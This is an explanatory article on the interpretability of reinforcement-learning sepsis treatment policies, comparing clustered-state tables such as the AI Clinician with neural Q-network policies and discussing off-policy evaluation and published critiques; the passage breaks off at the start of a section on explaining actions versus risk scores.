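# Interpretability of neural and clustering-based clinical treatment policies

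## What is a learned treatment policy, and what would it mean to understand one?

A treatment policy is a rule that maps a patient's condition to a treatment. A written hospital protocol is one example, and a doctor can read it in a few minutes. Researchers also derive treatment policies from hospital records using reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions whose results appear only later. The result is usually either a table that assigns a treatment to each cluster of similar patients, or a neural network that computes a recommendation from the patient's measurements. Both are hard for people to inspect. Interpretability researchers try to show what such a policy recommends and why, either by explaining the policy after training or by learning one that people can read.

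Much of this work concerns sepsis in intensive care. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) gives three reasons: doctors treat sepsis in a sequence of steps, the outcome is often life or death, and large collections of patient records exist.

### The running example

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Besides giving antibiotics, doctors keep up the patient's blood pressure mainly with two treatments. Intravenous fluids make up for low circulating blood volume, and vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline, counteract the widening of the blood vessels that sepsis causes, as *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* explains. Traditionally, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluid until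 it brings no further improvement (usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight), and then start vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. Over 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. Doctors still debate the right balance between the two treatments, and too much fluid can collect in the tissues and harm the organs.

Picture, then, a patient with sepsis whom the intensive-care team reassesses every four hours. Each time the team chooses one of five fluid doses and one of five vasopressor doses, which makes 25 possible combinations. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used dose levels that come to the following for a four-hour step:

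| Level | Fluid over four hours | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 mL | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 mL | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 mL | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

Other groups set these boundaries differently. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, reserved one level for no treatment and split the remaining doses into quartiles of what physicians had given, so "level 3" can mean different doses in different papers. The four-hour step is also a convention. It spread with the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy from Imperial College London, and ten of the 13 earlier studies that Sun and Tang list used only four-hour steps. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours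 on the same patients. The policies with one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, but only under one of the two training methods tested.

### States, actions and Q-values

The formal vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. The *state* summarizes the patient's condition and history at the moment of choice. It might include age, heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results and the treatments so far. The model makes the strong assumption that the state contains everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next. Gottesman and colleagues ask whether the state should record a patient's last dose of vasopressors, the cumulative dose over the stay, or every administration. The answer depends on the clinical problem, and an algorithm cannot recover information that the state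 leaves out.

An *action* is a treatment choice, here one of the 25 combinations. The *reward* is a number that scores what follows. In most sepsis studies it comes only at the end. Sun and Tang gave 100 points if the patient survived and zero otherwise, while Gottesman and colleagues also subtracted points for a death. Neither scheme directly rewards steadying the patient's blood pressure along the way. A *policy* maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action.

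To get from rewards to a policy, the usual algorithms estimate a *Q-value* for every pair of state and action. The Q-value is the total future reward to expect if the patient in that state receives that treatment and the policy governs all later choices. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, write the optimal Q-value in terms of itself:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

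Here *R* is the immediate reward, *P* is the probability that treatment *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* at the next step, and γ is a discount factor, at or slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The formula adds the immediate reward to the average value of the states that may follow, assuming the best available treatment is given in each. An algorithm starts from arbitrary Q-values and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle. The policy then recommends the treatment with the highest Q-value in the patient's current state.

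Suppose, as an invented example, that survival scores 100, death scores 0 and γ is 1, so a Q-value is an estimated percentage chance of survival. For one patient the estimates are 71 for no treatment, 78 for a level-1 dose of fluid alone, 81 for level-1 fluid with a level-1 vasopressor, and less than 71 for the other 22 combinations. The policy recommends the combination with the highest estimate, 81. A clinician who sees only that recommendation does not learn that the estimate for fluid alone was just three points lower, or how many past patients either estimate is based on.

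The clinicians in the records also followed a policy, even if nobody wrote it down. Researchers call the pattern of treatment in the data, averaged over many doctors and patients, the *behaviour policy*. In the data behind *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, clinicians gave neither treatment about 25% of the time and avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time. Records show what a doctor did but not how likely the doctor was to do it, so researchers have to estimate those probabilities. Sun and Tang estimated them by finding the moments in the data most similar to a given patient's state and counting how often clinicians made each choice. The *target policy* is the new policy that someone proposes and has to evaluate.

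### Why the learning happens offline

Reinforcement learning began as learning by trial and error. A program can lose many board games while learning to play well, but no hospital could let a program learn that way on its patients. For this reason, according to Zhao, most reinforcement learning in healthcare is offline, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of past records. For sepsis, these records usually come from MIMIC-III, an open database of more than 60,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012.

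Learning only from fixed records can leave Q-values too high, as Matsson (2025) explains in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*. The formula for the Q-value takes the maximum over the next actions. If the estimate for a rarely used treatment is too high by chance, the maximum selects that treatment and passes the error back to earlier states. A program that could try the treatment would soon get a worse result than expected and lower the estimate, but a program limited to fixed records can't make this correction.

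Gottesman and colleagues saw this effect in their sepsis experiments, where the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so aggressive treatment had a low estimated value. The data included no comparable untreated patients whose outcomes could have lowered the estimate for minimal treatment. The recommendations lacked *support*, which is the extent to which the records contain patients in a given state who received the recommended treatment. Some algorithms enforce a degree of support during learning. The one Sun and Tang used excludes any treatment whose estimated probability under the behaviour policy falls below a threshold.

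### Estimating the value of a policy that nobody has followed

Before anyone uses a target policy, somebody has to estimate how patients would fare under it, and the only data come from patients whom doctors treated in their own way. *Off-policy evaluation* is the name for this problem. A common solution, importance sampling, keeps the recorded outcomes but gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble what the target policy would have recommended. The weight of a patient is a product over all time steps:

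$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{behaviour}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

To weight a patient's outcome, we divide the probability that the target policy gives the recorded treatment by the probability that clinicians gave it at each step, then multiply these ratios together. For example, if a patient had two decisions, and the target policy would have chosen the recorded treatments with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 while clinicians chose them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, the ratios are 3 and 2 and the weight is 3 × 2 = 6. The estimated value of the target policy is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

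Because the weights are products, a few of them can grow very large while most shrink towards zero. The *effective sample size* measures how far this has gone:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose three patients have weights 8, 1 and 1. The effective sample size is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 10²/(64 + 1 + 1) = 100/66, or about 1.5 patients. If all three weights were equal, it would be three. With the unequal weights, the estimated survival rate depends mostly on the first patient. If that patient survived and the other two died, the weighted survival rate is 80%. If that patient died and the other two survived, it is 20%.

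Real figures are often as bad as the toy example. A policy that always names a single treatment assigns probability zero to everything else, so one disagreement with the physicians at any step reduces the patient's weight to zero. Among 3,855 test patients, Gottesman and colleagues found on average only 25 with a weight above zero under their learned policy. (They call this count the effective sample size; the formula above usually gives a smaller number and never a larger one.) Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 time steps against 13 in the whole dataset. Even a policy that always took the physicians' most common action matched only 167 patients. Matsson applied the formula to 2,297 sepsis patients and obtained an average of 14.0 for a policy from ordinary Q-learning and 1.7 for one from a deep Q-network, its neural counterpart.

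Researchers can raise the effective sample size by evaluating a version of the policy that is closer to what clinicians do. Sun and Tang mixed in the clinicians' probabilities at a rate of 10% and capped the importance weights. With four-hour steps, their main type of policy reached an effective sample size of about 162 from a test set of roughly 2,750 stays, but that figure is for the mixture rather than the learned policy itself.

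Even with a large effective sample size, an importance sampling estimate can be wrong, because the method depends on two conditions, which Matsson sets out. Clinicians must have had some chance of giving every treatment that the target policy might give in the same state. The state must also include every factor that influenced both the clinicians' choices and the patients' outcomes. Suppose clinicians withheld fluid from patients who looked swollen, and nobody recorded the swelling. The estimate would then attribute to the fluid a difference between patients that existed before treatment. No statistical test can confirm that the records include every such factor. Gottesman and colleagues therefore describe interpretability as a fallback for when quantitative checks are not enough, and advise asking expert clinicians whether the state leaves out something important. The limits of these checks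 are a good part of the reason to study interpretability here.

### Two ways of storing a policy

A *clustered-state policy* is a table that lists one treatment for each cluster of similar patient measurements. To build one, researchers sort four-hour blocks of patient data into clusters; the AI Clinician has 750, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They then count how often patients in one cluster moved to each of the others after each treatment, and divide by the total to get the probabilities *P* in the formula for the Q-value. With 750 clusters and 25 treatments, there are 18,750 Q-values to compute. The policy keeps the treatment with the highest Q-value in each cluster. For a new patient, a program finds the cluster whose centre is nearest to the patient's measurements and looks up its treatment.

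A *neural policy* uses a network instead of a lookup table. In the version that Sun and Tang built, each time step supplies 38 measurements and patient characteristics. A recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one step to the next, compresses the history so far into 128 numbers that serve as the state. A second network, with three layers, uses this state to estimate Q-values for the treatments. As *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, networks overcome the limits of tables as the number of possible states grows, and they do not force two somewhat different patients into the same cell. However, none of the 128 numbers has to correspond to anything a doctor would recognise.

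### Three things a clinician may want to know

A clinician who asks "Why does it say that?" may want any of several kinds of information. One is what the policy recommends for which patients, such as whether it tends to start vasopressors earlier than colleagues do or treats older patients differently. This question is about the policy as a whole, and one can answer it without knowing how the policy works inside.

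Or the clinician may want to know which inputs the choice depends on, such as whether the recommendation would change if the blood pressure were ten points higher. Gottesman and colleagues suggest changing the inputs to see whether the recommendation moves in the expected direction. They treat dependence on a clinically irrelevant input as a sign that something has gone wrong.

Finally, one can ask which past patients the treatment's Q-value is based on, how many there were, what happened to them, and how the chosen reward converted their outcomes into a number.

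The policy that undertreated the sickest patients shows how much the answers can differ. A summary of its recommendations would have exposed the odd pattern. A list of influential inputs might have put the severity score at the top, which would seem reassuring because severity ought to matter. Only checking the records would have shown that they contained no untreated severely ill patients, and so no evidence for the high estimated value of not treating them.

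*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups the field's methods in a similar way. Feature-importance explanations identify the inputs that affect a single choice, and policy-level explanations summarise long-run behaviour. Another group traces behaviour back to past experience or to parts of the decision process, such as the reward. This last group is close to the question about evidence but somewhat broader.

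### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

The first of two ways to get answers is to learn a policy that is *interpretable by design*, meaning that a person can read and follow the policy itself. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field of use, that make it easier for people to understand. For tables of clinical measurements, the constraint is usually sparsity, meaning few variables and few rules. The standard example is a short decision tree, which might assign a particular dose if lactate is above one value and blood pressure is below another. But some trees are hard to understand. Matsson compares a tree with two branching points, which anyone can follow, to one with 100 end points, which is much harder to take in. Rudin and colleagues also distinguish models whose full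 calculation a person can understand from models that are only partly open to inspection, and they generally prefer the former for this kind of data.

The other route is *post-hoc explanation*, which means training the policy in whatever form works, then using a separate method to explain its choices. The method may score how much each input contributed, or train a simpler *surrogate model* that imitates the policy and that people can read. This works on policies that already exist and places no limits on how they learn. Its weakness is that the explanation can disagree with the policy. Rudin and colleagues give an example from criminal justice, in which the news organisation ProPublica used an approximation to study COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. Race was important in the approximation, and by their account the journalists wrongly inferred that it was equally important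 in COMPAS itself. A surrogate for a sepsis policy could mislead a doctor in the same way. Zhao argues that the plausibility of a post-hoc explanation in healthcare is no evidence that it reflects the real causes.

Usage in the literature varies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which shares its main title with the 2022 survey, uses "interpretable policies" for both directly learned readable policies and readable surrogates. The difference matters considerably to a clinician, because the rules in a readable policy produce the recommendation, while the rules in a surrogate describe, with varying accuracy, a recommendation that another policy produced.

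Neither route guarantees that doctors will trust what they see, and Rudin and colleagues do not think it should. In their view, interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and a doctor who reads a policy's rules may well decide not to trust it. Researchers disagree about whether a policy needs an explanation to be safe, but a doctor who is free to overrule a recommendation needs some grounds for doing so.

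## Why is a table of patient clusters hard to understand?

The AI Clinician is the best-known clustered-state policy, and Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, describe its recommendations as clinically interpretable. Its table has 750 rows, with one treatment per row, so a determined reader could get through it in an afternoon. Whether the reader would understand the policy depends on what each row stands for, and so on how the researchers made the rows.

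### Building the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues used 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III. That figure excludes patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because decisions about those patients no longer aimed at survival. For each admission, they took up to 72 hours of data, from a day before the estimated onset of sepsis to two days after, and divided it into four-hour blocks.

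Each block has 48 variables, including age and other demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, the fluids and vasopressors already given, and the fluid balance. When a block contained several measurements of one variable, the team averaged them (as with heart rate) or added them up (as with urine output). They filled gaps by carrying the last measurement forward for a limited time, and then by using values from similar patients.

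Next they put the variables on a common scale. For most variables, they subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation, so a value of 1.5 means 1.5 standard deviations above average. They took logarithms of skewed variables first, and centred the yes-or-no variables on zero without rescaling them.

The clustering itself uses an algorithm called k-means. It starts with 750 provisional centres, assigns every block to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its blocks, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

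$$\sum_{i} \sum_{j=1}^{48} \left(x_{ij} - c_{k(i)j}\right)^2$$

Here *x* is the value of variable *j* in block *i*, and *c* is the value of the same variable at the centre, or centroid, of the block's cluster. Every standardised variable has equal weight in the sum, so a difference of one standard deviation in platelet count adds as much as the same difference in blood pressure. The team chose 750 clusters using statistical criteria that weigh closeness of fit against the number of clusters. They stayed below 1,000 because a larger table would have left many rows with very few patients.

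Komorowski and colleagues then counted how patients moved between clusters. With 750 starting clusters, 25 treatments and 750 next clusters, about 14 million transitions are possible. They discarded any that occurred fewer than five times, to restrict the policy to treatments that clinicians gave fairly often. Two extra states stand for death and discharge. The reward was 100 points for survival and -100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99, so a late death counted almost as much as an early one.

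The last step is policy iteration, which starts with a random treatment in every row and calculates the expected reward from each row under that policy. It then switches each row to the treatment with the highest Q-value, recalculates, and repeats until no row changes. The suggested dose is the median of the doses in the chosen level.

The policy recommends less fluid and more vasopressor on average than clinicians give. Komorowski and colleagues applied it to a second database, which covers 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive-care units. Clinicians there gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy recommended them 30% of the time.

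### What the table lets a reader check

Such a table can reasonably be called transparent because it is finite, so a reader can list every recommendation the policy can make. A similar table is available as a public benchmark, ICU-Sepsis. In *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) built their own clustered-state policy with one-hour blocks. They argue that a table makes any dependence on the patient's measurements explicit, and they think deep networks could not offer a comparable overview.

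The counts behind the table can also be inspected. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician from 18,143 patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same database, and designed an interface around it. The interface shows the estimated value of each treatment for the patient's row, how often clinicians chose it, and how many patients in that row later died. These figures give a clinician much of the evidence behind a recommendation.

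*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) reports an audit of this kind by the AI Clinician's own developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues. In 513 of the 750 rows, clinicians had given the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. The developers offer this as evidence that the policy avoids rare decisions, but in the other 237 rows, almost a third of the table, clinicians had given the recommended treatment 5% of the time or less.

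In a row of average size, 5% is about 13 blocks, and some of those may come from the same patient. The training set had 13,666 admissions, and the average stay in the data was about 14 blocks, which gives roughly 197,000 blocks. Divided evenly, that is about 260 blocks per row and ten per combination of row and treatment. The real counts are uneven because clinicians often gave no vasopressor, so some combinations have far more than ten blocks and many have fewer.

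Other researchers can repeat such checks using the code available through Imperial College London's *AI Clinician* page, but they have to obtain the patient data separately under licence.

### What a row leaves out

Suppose a clinician finds that a patient belongs to row 412. The table describes that row by its centroid, a list of 48 averages, rather than by a name such as "elderly patient with pneumonia and failing kidneys". Some of these averages match no real person. If 40% of the blocks in the row come from women, for example, the centroid is 40% female. To make the rows easier to describe, Sivaraman and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for each of the 750 rows and score which variables set its members apart.

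Komorowski and colleagues checked whether the clusters had clinical meaning by examining how diagnosis codes were distributed across them. They concluded that the clusters captured patients' diagnoses and medical histories "to some extent". That modest claim is reasonable, because k-means groups blocks with similar measurements, regardless of whether the patients responded to treatment in the same way or survived. The doses already given are among the 48 variables, so treatment has some influence on the clustering, but past doses have no special role in the similarity calculation. Patients who look alike on most variables can therefore share a cluster even if they need different care.

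Suppose two patients each match the centroid of one row on all but one variable. The first patient's blood pressure is 1.5 standard deviations below the centroid. The second patient's level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, is 1.5 standard deviations above it. Each patient's squared distance from the centroid is 1.5², or 2.25, so if no other centroid is closer, both belong to the row and get its treatment. A doctor might want to start a vasopressor for the first patient and be careful with fluid for the second. But the table lists only one treatment for the row, and the recommendation doesn't show how the patient differs from the average.

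With so many variables, even a large change in one of them may not move a patient to another row. If all 48 variables are independent and standardised, the squared difference between two randomly chosen patients in any one variable is 2 on average, because each patient contributes a variance of 1. The expected squared distance over all 48 variables is therefore 48 × 2 = 96. If one patient's blood pressure then falls by 2 standard deviations, which could be an emergency, the expected squared distance rises by 2² = 4, to 100. If the variables are also normally distributed, the squared distance between random pairs has a standard deviation of about 20, so a change of 4 is hard to notice.

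This calculation is idealised. Real measurements are correlated, so a patient whose blood pressure collapses will usually soon have other abnormal values, which add to the distance. Patients in one cluster are also closer together than random pairs. Finally, the patient's row depends on which centroid is nearer, not on the total distance. If two neighbouring centroids differ by half a standard deviation in blood pressure, a fall of 2 standard deviations shifts the comparison between their squared distances by 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 in favour of the centroid with the lower pressure. A clinician would have to compute the distances to find out whether this outweighs the other 47 variables, because nobody can see the boundary between two rows by reading the table.

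Conversely, a patient almost halfway between two centroids can move to a different row after a trivial change in one laboratory value, and the recommended dose may jump. Similarly, when Böck and colleagues mapped their clusters, they found a region where a treatment had a clearly worse estimated outcome in a neighbouring cluster than in the one they were examining. They smoothed the values across neighbouring clusters for their maps, but a plain lookup table has no such smoothing.

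### Close values and unstable rows

A row with one treatment in it looks like a firm instruction. When Sivaraman and colleagues displayed the Q-values behind these instructions, they found that the AI Clinician often gives several treatments similar values, so no treatment stands out clearly. They observed this while using the interface and do not report a measured rate, but they thought it important enough to design a display that offers clinicians several treatments instead of one.

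When the values are close, the second-best treatment may be almost as good as the best by the policy's own estimate. The ranking may also be due to chance. If a treatment's value is estimated from about ten blocks, a few more deaths among those patients could put another treatment first.

The rows can also change from run to run, because k-means settles on different clusters depending on the random centres it starts from. Komorowski and colleagues dealt with this by building 500 models, each with its own clustering and its own random 80% of the MIMIC-III data. They used importance sampling to estimate the value of each model's policy on the remaining patients, and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. The published table describes only that policy, so studying its rows does not show whether the other 499 recommended the same treatments.

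One of their checks shows roughly how much the result depends on the clustering. They held the chosen policy fixed and re-estimated the clinicians' behaviour policy with 500 different clusterings. In 66.4% of these runs, the lower bound for the AI Clinician's value was above the upper bound for the clinicians' value. In the other third, the comparison did not show a clear advantage for the AI Clinician, although neither its policy nor the clinicians' recorded decisions had changed.

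Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that more clusters preserve finer differences between patients but leave many states with few observations. Böck and colleagues tested the number of clusters more thoroughly than anyone else mentioned here. They ran k-means 50 times for each of 19 cluster numbers, which produced 950 clusterings of the same patients. To choose among these, they split the data in half and estimated each cluster's value under the clinicians' policy in both halves. They preferred clusterings in which many clusters' values differed by less than 15 points between the halves, on a scale from −100 to 100.

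They first planned to compare the values of the best policy in each half. This failed, partly because the treatment that seemed best in one half sometimes did not occur in the other. This suggests that some rows' recommendations depend on which patients happened to be in the training data, which is a problem for anyone trying to interpret them.

Böck and colleagues then learned policies from 80% of the patients and tested them in a simulator built from the other 20%. With more than 600 clusters, the simulated recovery rate was close to 100% on the training patients. On the test patients it fell to about 90%, which was the clinicians' level. Results for one policy with 600 clusters were as follows:

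| Outcome measured | Policy, training patients | Policy, test patients | Clinicians, test patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival to 90 days | 99.80% | 88.76% | 85.41% |
| Survival to 28 days | 99.95% | 87.08% | 89.57% |

The paper's claim of superhuman performance is based on the 90-day figures. By the 28-day measure, the policy did worse than the clinicians on the test patients. The near-perfect training results are, if anything, a reason for caution, because a fine-grained table can closely fit chance patterns in its training data, and a reader who looks only at the rows cannot tell them from real medical patterns.

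A third choice is the filter for rare treatments. Komorowski and colleagues discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, while Sivaraman and colleagues estimated values only for treatments with more than five observations in a given row of the table. Neither team reports how a stricter or looser limit would change the recommendations, but it could change them. Suppose that in one row clinicians gave treatment A six times, with an estimated value of 85, and treatment B 90 times, with an estimated value of 80. A filter that requires more than five observations keeps A, and the policy recommends it. If the filter required ten, the policy would recommend B. The filter's effect also depends on the number of clusters. Splitting the row in two might leave three uses of A in each half, and the filter would then remove A from both.

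These comparisons mostly concern the estimated performance of whole policies. They do not show how often the advice for the same patient changes when the researchers run the clustering again, which might be what a doctor most wants to know. Researchers could easily measure this by building the table many times, looking up the same patients in each version, and counting the disagreements.

### The critique by Jeter and colleagues

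Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) published a long list of objections to the AI Clinician four months after it appeared, in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The AI Clinician team replied the following month.

One objection is that a "zero-drug" policy, which never gives fluid or vasopressor, had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment in most of the 500 models. Jeter and colleagues took this as a sign that either the model or the evaluation was faulty. They suspected importance sampling, because a policy could score well under it by disagreeing with doctors about the sickest patients, whose deaths would then hardly count against the policy.

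In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues said that the zero-drug figure was meaningless because, for that policy, the method keeps only patients who received no drugs, and those are the healthiest. They denied that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way. If it did, they argued, it would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Their explanation of the zero-drug result is convincing, but it also confirms that the method can rank a harmful policy above ordinary care because of which patients it keeps. The vasopressor argument rules out only the simplest form of this bias. Describing the patients who had the most weight in the AI Clinician's own estimate would have answered the criticism more directly.

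Other objections are about time. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours if a doctor starts a vasopressor quickly. The average for that four-hour block may look normal, so the patient seems to have received a vasopressor despite normal blood pressure, and an algorithm could learn to treat other patients that way. Jeter and colleagues added that a table of current states can't capture trends such as rapid deterioration. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data. They disputed that giving vasopressors to patients without low blood pressure is always wrong, citing a trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment improved the control of shock. But they acknowledged that their first model might have learned some incorrect decisions and said it was not ready for clinical use.

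Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the work. Their version recommended no treatment for one patient over many hours when blood pressure was often below the usual target of 65 mmHg. This is weak evidence against the AI Clinician. They used one-hour blocks and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, so they were testing a different model on a sicker group. This objection appears in the reply, along with the point that a single patient proves little. However, Jeter and colleagues had asked for the original code in October 2018 and received a link only in February 2019, days before they published.

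They had also complained that nobody had shown how well the transition counts fit the data. In response, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient histories, starting from randomly chosen states and following the clinicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average history lasted 14.51 blocks, compared with 14.42.

This test is easier to pass than it looks. A model made by counting transitions will reproduce the average mortality and length of stay of the records it came from, as long as the simulated patients start in the same states and receive the clinicians' treatments. This would be true even if all patients were in a single cluster. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the 750 clusters separate patients who need different care, or that the model predicts what would happen under a different policy.

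The last dispute is about interpretability. The 2018 paper based its claim on random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. It trained them to predict, from the patient's variables, whether clinicians gave a drug and whether the AI Clinician recommended it, ignoring the dose. It then ranked the variables by how much each contributed to the predictions, and concluded that the policy relied mainly on clinically sensible ones.

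Jeter and colleagues objected that the rankings for the two policies should have been nearly identical and that the differences were random. Komorowski and colleagues were right to reject this, because the forests predict the decisions of two different policies, so the rankings ought to differ. The critics' stronger example was an imagined policy that copies clinicians except when a patient has many existing illnesses, in which case it withdraws treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answered that their method would reveal the influence of those illnesses, as they designed it to do. It would, but the ranking doesn't show the direction of that influence. Existing illnesses could rank first whether a policy withdraws treatment from such patients or treats them more intensively.

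The ranking averages over all patients and all time steps. Komorowski and colleagues agree with their critics that it does not make the recommendation for any single patient interpretable.

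## Why does a neural policy hide the reasons for its recommendations?

A neural policy computes new Q-values for each patient instead of looking them up in a table, so patients who differ only slightly can get different recommendations even though no one drew a boundary between them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example for sepsis, developed by a team that included two of the AI Clinician's developers. Researchers disagree about whether this policy is interpretable, partly because they mean different things by the word.

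### From 48 measurements to 25 Q-values

The team used data from 17,898 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, 2,315 of whom died. They described each four-hour block with 48 numbers, as in the AI Clinician, and fed these directly into a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. In its first layer, each of 128 units multiplies the 48 numbers by its own weights, adds up the products, and halves the total if it is negative (this description omits a rescaling step). A second layer of 128 units does the same with the results of the first. These two layers alone have 48 × 128 + 128 × 128 = 22,528 weights.

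The network then splits into two streams. One estimates how good the patient's state is, whatever the next treatment, and the other estimates the advantage of each of the 25 treatments. In simplified form, the network adds them:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$$

Training uses single steps from the records. Each step has a state *s*, the treatment *a* that clinicians gave, a reward *r* and the next state *s′*. The network's estimate for that state and treatment should move towards a target:

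$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{old}}\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

The current network selects the best next treatment, and an older copy of the network estimates that treatment's value. Separating selection from estimation reduces the overestimation of Q-values. If the reward is −0.5, the older copy's estimate is 9, and γ is 1, the target is 8.5. If the current network's estimate for the present treatment is 7.9, training adjusts the weights slightly to bring it closer to 8.5. Raghu and colleagues repeated this for 80,000 batches of 32 steps.

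A neural network uses the same weights for all patients, so a correction for one patient also changes the Q-values of others. Thousands of patients have influenced every Q-value, and there is no list of the relevant ones. With a clustered table, a reader can at least count the patients in a cluster who received the recommended treatment.

### Two meanings of "interpretable"

In their abstract, Raghu and colleagues call the learned policies "clinically interpretable" and similar to physicians' policies in important respects. Their evidence is a set of charts showing how often doctors and the policy chose each treatment, with separate charts for patients with low (under 5), medium (5 to 15) and high (over 15) SOFA scores. SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, rates the failure of six organ systems, and sicker patients score higher. At low and medium scores, doctors and the policy both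 used vasopressors sparingly, which makes clinical sense because many patients with sepsis do not have low blood pressure.

In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) point out that a neural policy recommended lower vasopressor doses for severely ill patients than clinicians gave. The policy was a black box, so its reasons for doing this were hard to interpret. The researchers think a lack of transparency like this would be unacceptable in clinical practice.

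The two teams agree about what the policy did. Raghu and colleagues reported the discrepancy themselves, suspected that the data included too few severely ill patients, and said that relying on the policy for such patients might not be advisable. But they were asking what the policy recommends for which patients. Matsson and colleagues want to know why, which covers the other two questions: which inputs led to the low doses, and what evidence in the records supported them.

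The charts are a coarse answer even to the first question. Doctors and a policy may each give vasopressors to 15% of patients but choose different patients. A policy that always agreed with doctors would add nothing, so its recommendations would matter most where they differ from doctors' choices, and resemblance to doctors explains those recommendations least.

Raghu and colleagues also compared mortality with the gap between the dose the policy recommended and the dose doctors gave. At medium SOFA scores, mortality was lowest where the two doses matched. This only weakly supports the policy, because doctors may give unusual doses to unusually ill patients, who die more often whatever the policy recommends.

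### Measurements that lose their names

The 128 sums in the first layer have no clinical names, unlike the 48 inputs. Some policies mix the measurements even before the Q-network receives them. One version of the policy in an earlier paper by the same team, *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), used a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns the measurements into a new set of numbers, most of them close to zero, and learns to reconstruct the original measurements from them. These numbers then replace the measurements as the patient's state.

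The team plotted deaths against the two main directions of variation in this encoding and found a clear gradient, so the encoding contained information about prognosis. But the plot does not show which measurements led to a particular dose. The encoding also changed the policy. The version with the autoencoder avoided vasopressors more clearly than the one with the original measurements, although both had the same training data and reward.

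*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) uses an encoding with some named parts, which represent quantities from a simple model of the circulation. In that model, mean blood pressure is the blood pumped per heartbeat, times the heart rate, times the resistance of the vessels, divided by 60. A clinician can make sense of these quantities, but the measurements do not always determine them. Halving the resistance and doubling the blood per beat gives the same mean pressure, although the first change might call for a vasopressor and the second would not. Nanayakkara and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The state also includes ten unnamed numbers that summarise past laboratory results.

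### Why an action is harder to explain than a risk score

Suppose a risk score gives a patient a 30% chance of dying in hospital. This is a single number about patients under ordinary care, and a hospital can check it by counting how many patients with that score die. Explaining the score requires showing which measurements raised or lowered it.

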